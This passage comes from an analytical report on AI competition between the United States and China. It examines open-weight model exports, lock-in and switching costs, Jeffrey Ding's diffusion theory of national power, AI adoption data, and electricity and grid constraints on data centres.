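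Open-weight models reach foreign customers without a sales visit or a licence from Washington. A developer in Lagos can download Qwen in an afternoon and run it on a local machine, which addresses the worries about dependence that hamper the American programme. Chinese open models also cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones, according to Fortune.

China's open-weight models bring in little money because anyone can copy them. Some of what users spend on them also goes to the companies that run them, which need not be Chinese. OpenRouter offered models from 131 such providers by late 2026, up from 78 a year earlier, and several often compete to serve the same model. Beijing also cannot switch off a model that a foreign company has already downloaded. Open-weight exports have won China many users and considerable prestige, but they give it less direct control than a Chinese-built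 network would.

### Is a large share worth holding?

The market-share view relies on platform reasoning about network effects (users and developers attract one another), switching costs, and influence over technical standards. The Washington Examiner article applies this reasoning to countries, arguing that a government's choice of AI supplier becomes "nearly impossible to reverse once the infrastructure is in place".

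The market for models has not behaved like that so far. Llama led open-weight AI in 2023 and 2024, but Fortune reports that its share of traffic through routing services such as OpenRouter has since fallen below 1%. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2025) found that DeepSeek's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from nearly 80% to 40% during 2025 as other Chinese models replaced it. Tunguz later described MiniMax and Kimi taking the lead among open models, along with further launches from Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek had regained the lead by November 2026.

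OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so it exaggerates how interchangeable models are in the wider market. But there are signs of switching elsewhere too. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a June survey by the bank UBS, which reported that 60% of companies were limiting their AI spending and that some were sending work to open or Chinese models.

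Tunguz thought that even large price differences had shifted demand only partly, because customers kept paying more for private models in their most important work. Private models' three-quarters share of spending suggests he is still right. But high spending is weak evidence of lock-in, which keeps customers even after a better offer appears. Customers may be paying for quality, in which case they would leave once a cheaper model became good enough.

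Switching costs affect whether a customer moves to a cheaper supplier. Suppose a firm pays $10,000 a month for AI and could get equally good work elsewhere for $2,000. If switching costs $40,000 in programming and testing, the firm recovers that in five months and will probably move. A hospital group with the same bill might have to spend $2 million to replace software, retrain staff and repeat safety checks. Recovering that would take more than 20 years, so the group stays with its current supplier.

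Falling prices strengthen lock-in for a customer whose use stays the same, because they shrink the savings from switching. If both suppliers' prices fell by 84%, as OpenRouter's average price did between January and November, the first firm would save only $1,280 a month by switching and would need 31 months to recover the cost. But paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 52-fold over the same months, so total spending rose 8.4-fold, and heavy users have more to gain from switching than they did a year ago.

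The average price fell mainly because customers found cheaper ways to use AI, not because of a price war. According to 凤凰网, OpenRouter estimates that repeated use of cached text accounted for 33% of the fall and customers' moves to cheaper open-weight models for 28%. New models with lower launch prices accounted for only about 3%.

Lock-in is strongest where a product is physical or deeply embedded in an organisation's work. A data centre lasts for years, and France took years to move its health data. The United States leads in chips and clouds, while China leads in tokens from open-weight models, which customers can replace most easily. If market share is valuable because of lock-in, the American position is more durable than it looks from token counts.

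American advisers disagree on how much lock-in to seek. Just Security presents the full-stack package as a way to keep customers from switching to Chinese suppliers. CNAS (2025) advises companies in the exports programme to use interoperable standards, which let customers combine and replace products from different suppliers, so that buyers need not fear depending on one company. The two aims are compatible if the standards make it easy to switch between American suppliers, but the same standards may also make it easy to switch to a Chinese supplier such as Alibaba.

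Market share also gives a government political leverage, because it can threaten to cut off foreign customers. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* records that the United States placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. Even an 18-day restriction gives foreign customers a reason to keep an open-weight model ready as a substitute, so a government that uses this leverage may lose some market share.

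## Does using AI widely matter more than inventing it first?

A country can sell AI to the whole world and make little use of it at home. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks use at home matters more to national power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the states that spread new technologies through their whole economies gained most from past industrial revolutions, whether or not they had invented those technologies. If AI follows that pattern, a lead of a few months over China matters less than how many American factories, clinics and offices use AI well.

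### How a technology raises national power

Ding's theory concerns general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. Electricity is the standard example. Such technologies raise productivity slowly because businesses have to reorganise around them. When factories first bought electric motors, many just replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came once each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the floor around the flow of work. That change took decades and required new buildings and many electricians.

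According to the rival account, leading-sector theory, a country rises by dominating a few new industries while they are young and growing fast. A government that accepts this theory will fund basic research, train a small number of brilliant scientists and try to stop their discoveries from leaking abroad. Ding expects the gains to come later and from many industries at once. In his account, ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to a particular mill or hospital are the scarce resource, so technologies spread fastest in countries with the best "skill infrastructure", his term for the schools, courses and professional associations that train them.

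These theories match the two camps in the AI debate only roughly. Supporters of a superintelligence race share the leading-sector assumption that an early monopoly benefits the country that holds it, but they expect a much larger benefit, since a decisive strategic advantage might be permanent. The market-share view is closer to Ding's, but it counts customers in any country. When a bank in Nairobi runs an American model, it adds to American market share, but the diffusion happens in Kenya's economy.

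### Three industrial revolutions and a statistical test

The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) summarises Ding's comparison of the two theories in three periods. In Britain between about 1780 and 1840, productivity and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades after inventions such as the spinning jenny. Cotton and iron alone therefore can't explain why Britain overtook France and the Netherlands. Ding credits the spread of machinery and factories across many industries. That spread depended on a large supply of mechanics, some of whom learned at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes.

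The United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914, although Germany had the best chemists. Ding told The GW Hatchet, his university's student newspaper, that German universities dominated chemical research but did not create the profession of chemical engineering. American engineers applied the same basic processes in one industry after another. American manufacturers also spread machine tools and interchangeable parts widely.

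Japan is the most useful case because the theories predict different results. By the 1980s Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, so leading-sector theory implies that Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it never did. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because its businesses used computers more widely, helped by a larger supply of software engineers and computer scientists, and that this wider use produced the productivity boom of the 1990s.

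He also ran a statistical test on a larger group of countries, using data from 1995 to 2020, and found that those with stronger software-engineering education tended to use computers more. This is weaker evidence than the Japanese case, because rich countries can afford both computers and good universities, and because the test doesn't show that diffusion makes a country powerful.

The journal Asia Policy published four reviews of the book, with a reply from Ding (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*). David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to catch up, because it had far fewer people and avoided economic reform after 1990. He calculates that 3% annual growth would have made Japan's economy worth about $11 trillion in 2019 instead of $6.2 trillion. Ding replies that the challenge was real, since Japan's output per person reached about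 85% of the American level in the early 1990s and its total output 71%. China's total is now around 65%. Ding addresses population but not reform, and avoiding reform may slow a country's growth for many reasons besides a shortage of computers.

Daniel Drezner objects that the theory explains the past but offers little help with the present, since nobody can be sure whether a new technology is general-purpose until it has spread. The objection is weaker for AI than for most technologies. In a China Leadership Monitor article, Ding cites a study of job advertisements that found machine learning more likely to be general-purpose than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain.

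Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make the more damaging criticism that Ding identifies good skill institutions by looking at which countries succeeded. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify what makes them effective. These institutions provided night lectures in one century and computer science degrees in another, so a minister who accepts the theory still won't learn from it which institutions to build for AI.

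### The army that learned to use the tank

The tank is a well-known military example of the same gap between inventing and using. Britain first sent tanks into battle on the Somme in September 1916. Beginning in May 1940, Germany used them to defeat France in six weeks, although the French and British together had more tanks and many French ones had thicker armour. The Germans concentrated theirs in panzer divisions with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers, put radios in most of them, and coordinated them with aircraft. The French scattered many of theirs among slower infantry units. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argued more generally in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that an innovation's cost and the amount of reorganisation it requires determine which armed forces manage to adopt it.

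The tank shows that better organisation can beat better equipment, but Germany still lost the war to countries that outproduced it. That outcome fits an argument in *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe's study of how electricity affected armed forces. They find that general-purpose technologies change warfare broadly and after a delay, largely by making the civilian economy more productive, and that they favour armed forces backed by a strong industrial base.

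Nuclear weapons are a counterexample. The United States used the atomic bomb within a month of first testing it, with one specially trained air group and no reform of the rest of its forces. Whether AI resembles the tank or the bomb depends on how it is used. An army that wants AI in its logistics, its intelligence analysis and thousands of drone units must change how most of its people work, but a small team could carry out an AI-run cyberattack.

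### Two essays against the AGI race

Two essays brought this reasoning into the American debate about AI in August and September 2025. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu, a technology analyst, published "Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I." in The New York Times on 19 August. In the passage reproduced by the blog New Savanna (2025), they say it is uncertain how soon anyone can achieve AGI. They worry that the industry's fixation on it alienates the public and bypasses "crucial opportunities to use the technology that already exists", leaving the country at risk of falling behind China. Five months earlier, Schmidt had co-written "Superintelligence Strategy", which treats a bid for superintelligence as a cause for sabotage. The two positions are compatible, since a race to superintelligence could be both dangerous and a distraction.

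Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a defence analyst, made the case at greater length in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, in Foreign Affairs. They began with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had compared his company's work to the Manhattan Project and posted a picture of the Death Star the day before it released GPT-5. GPT-5 was a modest improvement. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a government that plans for AGI to arrive soon will neglect the real contest, which is over adoption.

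Both essays relied partly on a judgement about AI's capabilities, much of which became outdated in 2026. In the summer of 2025, it was reasonable to infer from GPT-5 that progress was slowing and that AI would remain a tool that people had to prompt and check at every step. Since then, AI has taken over most of the coding at the leading laboratories, and agents have attacked real companies. Schmidt and Xu's claim that the arrival date is uncertain still holds, but the plausible dates are now much nearer.

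The case for adoption doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. A hospital gains nothing from a better model it doesn't use, and the more a model can do, the more a country loses by leaving it idle. Short leads strengthen the case, because a country that can get a nearly equal model a few months later loses little by coming second and may gain a lot by using it better.

But events in 2026 weakened the argument for diffusion in one respect. Intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research, requires AI to spread through only a handful of companies, whose staff are the world's most skilled users of it. Those companies changed how they work within about two years. If AI research is the use that decides the contest, national diffusion hardly matters to the outcome, and Ding's history offers little guidance about a technology whose most important users are the companies that make it.

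### China's "AI Plus"

A week after Schmidt and Xu's essay, China's cabinet, the State Council, released a policy that seemed to confirm their account of the country. *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually shortened to "AI Plus", directs every province and ministry to bring AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered what the document calls an intelligent economy and smart society.

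The official target covers only devices and agents, though many English summaries turned it into a promise that AI will be in 70% of the economy. It is also unclear whether the 70% refers to people, firms or products. The smart devices that the State Council lists elsewhere include connected cars, AI-equipped phones and computers, home appliances, wearables and robots. China could therefore get much of the way to 70% as people replace their phones, even if its factories and clinics don't change how they work. Victor Seow, a historian who also reviewed Ding's book, asked what counts as successful uptake and by whose metrics, a question that applies to this target too.

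The rest of the policy is more concrete. It calls for national bases where companies can test AI applications, rules that tolerate failed trials, and public money and procurement to support AI. Universities are to consider giving course credit for contributions to open-source projects. Later documents cover particular sectors. A manufacturing plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for three to five general-purpose models to be applied deeply in industry and for specialised models covering every sector. The *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) is the closest China has come to a national policy on what Ding would call skill infrastructure.

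Ding judged in his book that the United States was better placed than China to spread AI. In a 2023 article, he argued that China was good at producing innovations but poor at spreading them, which left it far from being a scientific and technological superpower. On that reading, China's AI Plus is an attempt to fix a weakness. Horowitz and Kahn share much of Ding's theory but draw a gloomier conclusion about America, so the theory alone isn't enough to determine who is ahead.

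China is also trying to advance the technology itself. The same document calls for breakthroughs in AI chips, very large computing clusters and new model designs. DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a stage on the way to superintelligence. The American Action Plan of July 2025 names slow adoption, especially in large established organisations, as a bottleneck. The governments differ in emphasis, and companies in both countries are pursuing both wide adoption and more advanced AI.

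### Who uses AI now

Adoption figures vary widely because surveys count different things. The main sources on adoption by firms are the US Census Bureau and Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. The polling company Gallup asks American employees about their own use, and the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, estimates how many Chinese people use generative AI.

| Source and date | Population | What counts as use | Result |
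|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, August 2025 | US firms | Using AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | About 10% |
| Census Bureau, end of 2025 | US firms | Using AI in any business function in the past two weeks | About 17% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms with ten or more staff | Using at least one of a list of AI technologies | 20% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2025 | US employees | Using AI at work at least a few times a year | 45% |
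| China Internet Network Information Center, June 2025 | People in China | Using generative AI for any purpose | 36.5% |

The Census Bureau's figure jumped in a few months mostly because the bureau broadened its question. The European figure looks higher than the American ones, but it leaves out the smallest firms, which use AI least, and includes older tools such as speech recognition. Only 10% of the employees in Gallup's survey used AI every day. China's 36.5%, about 515 million people, includes a teenager who asks a chatbot for help with homework but excludes a factory that uses AI to inspect welds. No row allows a direct comparison of American and Chinese firms. All the figures are about a year old or older, which is a long time in this market.

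Detecting AI's output avoids the problem of what people mean when they say they use it. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a program trained to recognise AI-written functions in Python code posted on GitHub. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of such functions by American programmers, a lead over other countries that was shrinking. An early draft put Germany at about 24% and China at about 12% at the end of 2024. The Chinese figure may be too low, because Chinese programmers often use other sites and could not easily use the leading American models. Even so, the study is one of the few that measure the United States and China in the same way, and it supports Ding's view that the United States was ahead.

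AI adoption by governments and armed forces lacks even a standard definition. The US Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI across 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier, but a single use might involve ten people or ten thousand. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a portal called GenAI.mil that gave about three million staff access to commercial AI models, though access is only the start of diffusion. China's armed forces publish nothing comparable, so claims that either military leads in adoption rest on purchases, exercises and official speeches.

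The evidence that AI helps individual workers is stronger than the evidence that it has raised national productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied an American software company's customer-support agents, most of whom worked in the Philippines. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15% on average, with the largest gains for novices. The study of Python code found a smaller effect, a 3.6% rise in quarterly output, with gains for experienced programmers but no significant gain for beginners. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records for 2023 and 2024, and found average time savings of about 3% and almost no effect on pay or hours.

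These results come from earlier and much weaker systems, so they probably understate what AI can do for a worker now. They are also what Ding's theory predicts for the early years of a general-purpose technology. Ding told The GW Hatchet that he expected no significant productivity gains before 2030. Disappointing statistics in 2026 would therefore not be evidence against AI's importance, which makes the theory hard to test in the years when it would be most useful.

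### Could agents spread themselves?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who have long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, reach Ding's conclusion by a different argument. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), their May 2025 essay called AGI a misleading milestone because AI's effects depend more on long-term diffusion than on sudden breakthroughs. By November 2026, when they published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* with Rishi Bommasani, they described AI as transformative, expected it to keep improving quickly and took the automation of AI research seriously, though without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They still argued that people and organisations would set the pace of change. They saw a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and urged governments to reform institutions and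 make society more resilient.

The main counter-argument, which Wei and Solingen raise as a question in their review, is that AI might differ from earlier technologies because its self-replication drives its diffusion. Unlike electricity, an AI agent can help install itself. It can write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff and do some of the work of the engineers whose scarcity used to slow diffusion. It is delivered over the internet and needs no new building. New companies that rely on agents from the start could also take customers from slower ones, so diffusion needn't wait for old organisations to change.

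If a country can rent AI systems that do competent engineering work, its technical schools matter less and its supply of compute matters more. That would undercut the part of Ding's theory about skills.

How much AI agents speed up diffusion depends on which steps of adoption they can shorten. Suppose a hospital needs 24 months to adopt an AI system: 8 for software and data, 6 for safety checks, 6 for retraining staff and 4 for contracts and approvals. Agents that do the software and data work ten times as fast would save about 7 months, leaving about 17. To finish in under a year, the hospital would also have to cut the other steps by about a third, and those depend on regulators, managers and nurses. Agents could shorten adoption by a larger share at a small software firm with no regulator and a dozen staff, where software and data may take up nearly all of the time.

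The speed of diffusion also determines how much a head start is worth. Suppose country A gets a new kind of AI six months before country B, but B spreads it faster and needs only 60% as long to reach every organisation that can use it. If adoption rises at a steady rate in both, B catches up after a time that depends on the lead and on the ratio of their speeds:

time to catch up = lead × A's diffusion time ÷ (A's diffusion time − B's diffusion time).

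With a six-month lead, that is 15 months in every row of the table below, unless A has finished by then.

| A's diffusion time | B's diffusion time | A's adoption when B catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 12 years | 6% |
| 2 years | 14 months | 63% |
| 1 year | 7 months | B doesn't catch up before A finishes |

At the historical pace in the first row, the inventor's head start disappears before AI has changed much of either economy, with nearly all the gains still to come. In the last row, the inventor leads throughout the transition, and the faster adopter completes it about a month later. The case for diffusion over invention is therefore strongest if Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that institutions set the pace of adoption, and it weakens as agents take over that work. So far, software companies seem to fit the second or third row, and hospitals, schools and ministries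 the first. Armed forces probably resemble hospitals for most purposes and software companies for cyber operations.

### Countries without frontier laboratories

Most governments have no laboratory that could win a race to superintelligence, so they can compete only by spreading the use of AI. Ding's history is encouraging for them because the United States overtook Britain while still trailing Germany in chemistry. In 2025, some of the heaviest users of AI were countries that build no leading models. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of that year, 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore used generative AI, against 28% in the United States. Eurostat found that 42% of Danish firms used AI, about twice the EU average.

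High adoption can make a small country richer without making it powerful. Ding defines great powers by economic size as well as efficiency, so Singapore could lead the world in AI use for decades without becoming one. It could still gain productivity, better public services and some bargaining power as a customer.

A country that relies on foreign AI becomes dependent on its suppliers. Wei and Solingen criticise Ding for concentrating on domestic institutions, when reliance on foreign platforms and standards can become a bottleneck. A country whose hospitals run on American models is exposed to decisions in Washington, such as the brief restriction on two Anthropic models in June 2026. The more widely a country uses foreign AI, the more it has to lose if the supplier withdraws, so a government that wants wide adoption has reason to pay for a second supplier before it needs one.

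Investing in skills is safer for such countries than building a national model. Engineers who can adapt any model to a local clinic or tax office stay useful when the best model changes, as it does every few months. Agents may take over much of that work, but officials will still have to decide what the agents are allowed to do and notice when they make mistakes.

If the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, using AI widely offers other countries little protection, because even efficient economies would be vulnerable. Countries without AI laboratories can't prevent this by adopting AI faster, so it is in their interest to seek agreements that stop anyone from gaining such an advantage.

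## Does electricity decide who can compete in AI?

Every use of AI, whether in a clinic or in a laboratory that automates its own research, draws electricity in a data centre. In the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the agency's head, Fatih Birol, argues that countries able to provide secure, affordable power quickly will be a step ahead. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so on this view it has an advantage that American laboratories will struggle to match.

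Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity. In 2025, data centres of every kind, including those that store email and stream video, used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, enough to supply about 95,000 American homes for a year. Data centres' use was 1.7% of the world total, which was 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Data centres built for AI used roughly 150 TWh.

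### From power station to token

High-voltage lines carry electricity from power stations to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage for the data centre. Equipment on the site converts the current to the form that chips need. Batteries smooth the load, which in an AI data centre can swing by more than half of capacity within a second. The chips use the power to train models or produce tokens. Nearly all the energy ends up as heat, and removing it takes additional power.

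Engineers measure this overhead by dividing a site's total power by the power its computers use. The ratio is 1.1 to 1.2 at the best large sites and 1.5 to 1.7 at older ones. An operator that lowered the ratio from 1.6 to 1.2 could run a third more computing on the same grid connection.

A site's size in gigawatts (GW) is the rate at which it can draw power, while terawatt-hours measure how much it uses over time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a 1 GW site with an average load of 80% uses

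1 GW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours = 7,008 GWh, or about 7 TWh a year.

If the site's overhead ratio is 1.2 and each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of memory and networking, the site can power about 417,000 chips.

The number of tokens a data centre produces depends on the model and the task. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini models used 0.24 watt-hours. At 0.3 watt-hours per request, a 1 GW site could answer about 64 billion requests a day, about 25 times as many as ChatGPT handled in mid-2025. But making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 because people used AI more and gave it harder tasks.

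Data centres worldwide use 485 TWh a year, an average draw of about 55 GW. In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA expects them to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. That is an average of 114 GW, and the increase equals the annual use of about 73 sites of 1 GW running at 80% load. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large AI projects have a combined planned capacity of around 50 GW. If companies built them all and ran them at 80% load, they would use 350 TWh a year, about two-thirds of the expected increase.

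### Enough energy, too few connections

The world can generate enough electricity for new data centres. The IEA expects global electricity use to rise by 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027, about four times the increase likely to come from data centres by 2030. But a data centre needs its power in one place and at almost every hour, and a company can put up the building in one to two years.

Grids expand much more slowly. A new connection takes five to ten years in many places, a large transformer takes two to three years to arrive, and a gas turbine can take about five. The leading turbine makers can build 50 to 60 GW a year, and American buyers alone ordered about 54 GW in 2025. Data-centre developers directly placed about a tenth of those American orders. Most of the rest came from utilities, which need turbines for factories and homes as well as data centres.

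Queues for grid connections exaggerate demand, partly because developers often apply in several places for a single project. By January 2026 large users in Texas, mostly data centres, had asked for more than 230 GW, while the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio began requiring new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they requested, even if they used less, and its queue fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

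Generating capacity is a separate problem. Utilities build enough power stations for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so many stand idle at other times. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 GW of new load if the new users cut back at peak times by a total of 0.25% of their yearly consumption. For a site that otherwise runs at full power all year, that is about 22 hours of use. The estimate leaves out local bottlenecks in the wires, so the grid in a particular town may not be able to deliver the extra power.

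Some regions don't have enough power stations. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, which has a huge cluster of data centres. It holds auctions to secure capacity in advance, and its December 2025 auction, for the year starting in June 2027, fell 6.6 GW short of its reliability target.

### The American and Chinese grids

The American figures below come from the Energy Information Administration and most of the Chinese ones from the National Energy Administration. All are for 2025, and several are rounded.

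| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | about 4,400 TWh generated | about 10,400 TWh used |
| Generating capacity at the end of the year | about 1,250 GW | 3,890 GW |
| Capacity added during the year | about 53 GW | 543 GW |
| Highest demand | about 760 GW | about 1,510 GW |
| Capacity other than wind and solar | about 900 GW | about 2,000 GW |

China's lead is large, but some published claims exaggerate it. Arbel and Tokson write that in 2024 China added more generating capacity than the entire US grid, but official figures imply that it added about 430 GW, roughly a third of the American total. China had about 2,920 GW at the end of 2023 and about 3,350 GW a year later, calculated from the 16.1% growth to 3,890 GW in 2025 reported in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). Even the record 543 GW added in 2025, reported in The Star's *China added record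 wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026), is less than half of US capacity. The claim would be about right for 2023 to 2025 together, when China added some 1,300 GW.

Capacity also overstates how much electricity China gained. Wind and solar made up 434 GW of the 2025 additions, and they produce nothing on still nights. Wind and solar accounted for 47.3% of China's total capacity but only 22% of its output, according to China's State Council (2026). At the same output per gigawatt, the new plants will produce around 600 TWh a year, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. But China's total demand grew by more than 500 TWh that year, which would take up most of the new output.

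Much of China's spare capacity is in coal. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) puts thermal capacity, most of it coal, at just over 1,500 GW, about equal to China's peak demand. Adding hydropower and nuclear gives a margin of about a third over the peak, while comparable American plants give a little under a fifth. These national margins are crude, since plants break down and rivers run low, but the difference is large.

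China is also used to faster growth in electricity use. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that American electricity use will rise by close to 2% a year until 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade. That adds about 90 TWh a year across all uses, roughly what 13 sites of 1 GW would consume. Chinese grid companies met more than five times that growth in 2025. They also run 46 ultra-high-voltage lines, which help to carry up to 370 GW between provinces, according to S&P Global. China publishes no national connection queue to compare with the American ones.

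Electricity prices in the United States and China differ less than capacity does. American industrial users pay almost 9 US cents per kilowatt-hour on average. China has no single price, but the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several inland provinces were offering data centres subsidies that would bring their price to about 5.6 cents. The subsidies were for companies that used Chinese chips, which need more power for the same work.

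### What governments and companies have done

The US government has concentrated on getting power to data centres faster. An executive order of July 2025 speeds up federal permitting for data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and for the power lines and plants that serve them. It also opens federal land to these projects. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked federal regulators to write national rules for connecting very large users of electricity. His department has also used emergency powers to stop old coal plants from closing. But faster permits don't shorten the wait for turbines, and states and counties control most decisions about where to build and what customers pay.

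Some developers generate their own power instead of waiting for a grid connection. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 400 MW of on-site gas turbines, and scaled them back once a 150 MW grid connection was ready. On-site power is expensive because turbines fail and need maintenance, and the IEA calculates that a site relying on them must install 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses. It expects on-site gas capacity to reach 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States, although satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the US projects.

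Technology companies have also paid to reopen closed nuclear reactors. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner aims to restart in 2027. Google made a similar deal for the 615 MW Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which is due back in 2029. Together they could power about one and a half data centers of 1 GW. Few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to reopen.

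Concern about household electricity bills has made data centres a political issue. New demand can lower prices where the grid has spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed costs, but it can raise them where utilities must build. In March 2026 several of the largest technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to provide or pay for the new generation and grid upgrades their data centres need. The pledge is voluntary, and state regulators still decide how utilities divide their costs among customers.

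Opposition can also stop projects. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion, according to the tracking group Data Center Watch. They can point to emissions from data centres, which Kitson reports will rise by 70% by 2030.

Since 2022 China's "East Data, West Compute" programme has steered data centres towards eight hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou, which have cheap land and plentiful wind, solar, coal or hydropower. Local governments then built more than customers wanted. In July 2025 Reuters reported that many of the country's data centres were only 20% to 30% used. President Xi Jinping has warned against overinvestment, and many projects have since been cancelled. These sites are not underused because they lack electricity. Some have old chips or are too far from their customers, so they can't readily be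 used to train leading models.

### When power is the limit, and when chips are

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt including its chips, so a 1 GW site costs about $45 billion. Spread over five years, without interest, that is $9 billion a year. The table below excludes staff and maintenance.

| Price of power per MWh | Where a site might pay it | Yearly power bill | Share of yearly cost |
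|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Cheap grid power in Texas or Louisiana | $0.4 billion | 4% |
| $90 | About the average for American industry | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| $200 | On-site gas with less reliable turbines | $1.4 billion | 13% |

Cheap power alone won't decide who competes. A Chinese site paying $56 per megawatt-hour would save about $240 million a year compared with a site paying $90, which is less than 3% of the yearly cost.

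Delay costs far more than expensive power. On the same assumptions, a company that has bought its chips but can't switch them on loses about $9 billion in a year as the chips and building lose value. Paying $200 per megawatt-hour for power instead of $60 would cost it an extra $1 billion over the same year. This explains why developers accept expensive on-site gas.

A country's computing is limited by whichever it runs out of first, chips or connected power. If a country has chips that would draw 10 GW but only 8 GW of powered sites, a fifth of its chips sit idle, and each extra gigawatt of power adds an eighth to its computing. If another country has 10 GW of powered sites but chips that would draw only 3 GW, it can increase its computing at once by adding chips, but not by adding power.

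The United States has sometimes resembled the first country. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could end up with chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to power. Morales likewise describes power grids as the real bottleneck in 2026. But chip supply has tightened too, and the IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027. Despite both shortages, AI data centres' electricity use grew by 50% in 2025.

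China resembles the second country. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. An estimate of the electricity China uses for AI supports his claim. If China has 15% of the world's AI compute, the higher of the estimates for its share, and its chips use as much power per calculation as chips elsewhere, they consume about 23 TWh a year, or 0.2% of the country's electricity.

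Chinese chips are less efficient than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a large Huawei system used about four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable one for less than twice the computing, or roughly 2.4 times as much power per calculation. If the United States has 70% of the world's AI compute, its fleet draws about 105 TWh a year. China would need about 250 TWh a year to match that fleet using only chips like Huawei's, which is half of one year's normal growth in Chinese electricity demand. At $56 per megawatt-hour, the extra power for a Chinese site that matched a 1 GW American one would cost about $550 million a year. Cheap, plentiful power therefore makes inefficient chips affordable for China, but it can't replace chips that its factories can't make.

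If China learned to make enough chips, its grid would let it expand faster than the United States, and electricity would then matter in much the way Birol suggests. Arbel and Tokson think competitors may have the advantage over American laboratories once hardware and electricity limit progress. Their figure for 2024 is inflated, but this barely weakens their argument because the true figure is still about nine times what the United States added that year.

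American companies can also build abroad. The Gulf states are the obvious place because they have cheap energy and money to invest, but the war in the Middle East has disrupted gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and data centres have come under attack. Safer places can lack grid capacity. Developers in the Canadian province of Alberta asked for 16 GW of connections, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped them at 1.2 GW.

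If the United States built more at home to get round the limits of its grid, it would still depend on China for some essential parts. China refines 99% of the world's gallium, which is used in the electronics that lower the voltage for AI chips. It also has about 99% of the capacity to make the type of lithium battery that most storage systems use.

### Different goals, different loads

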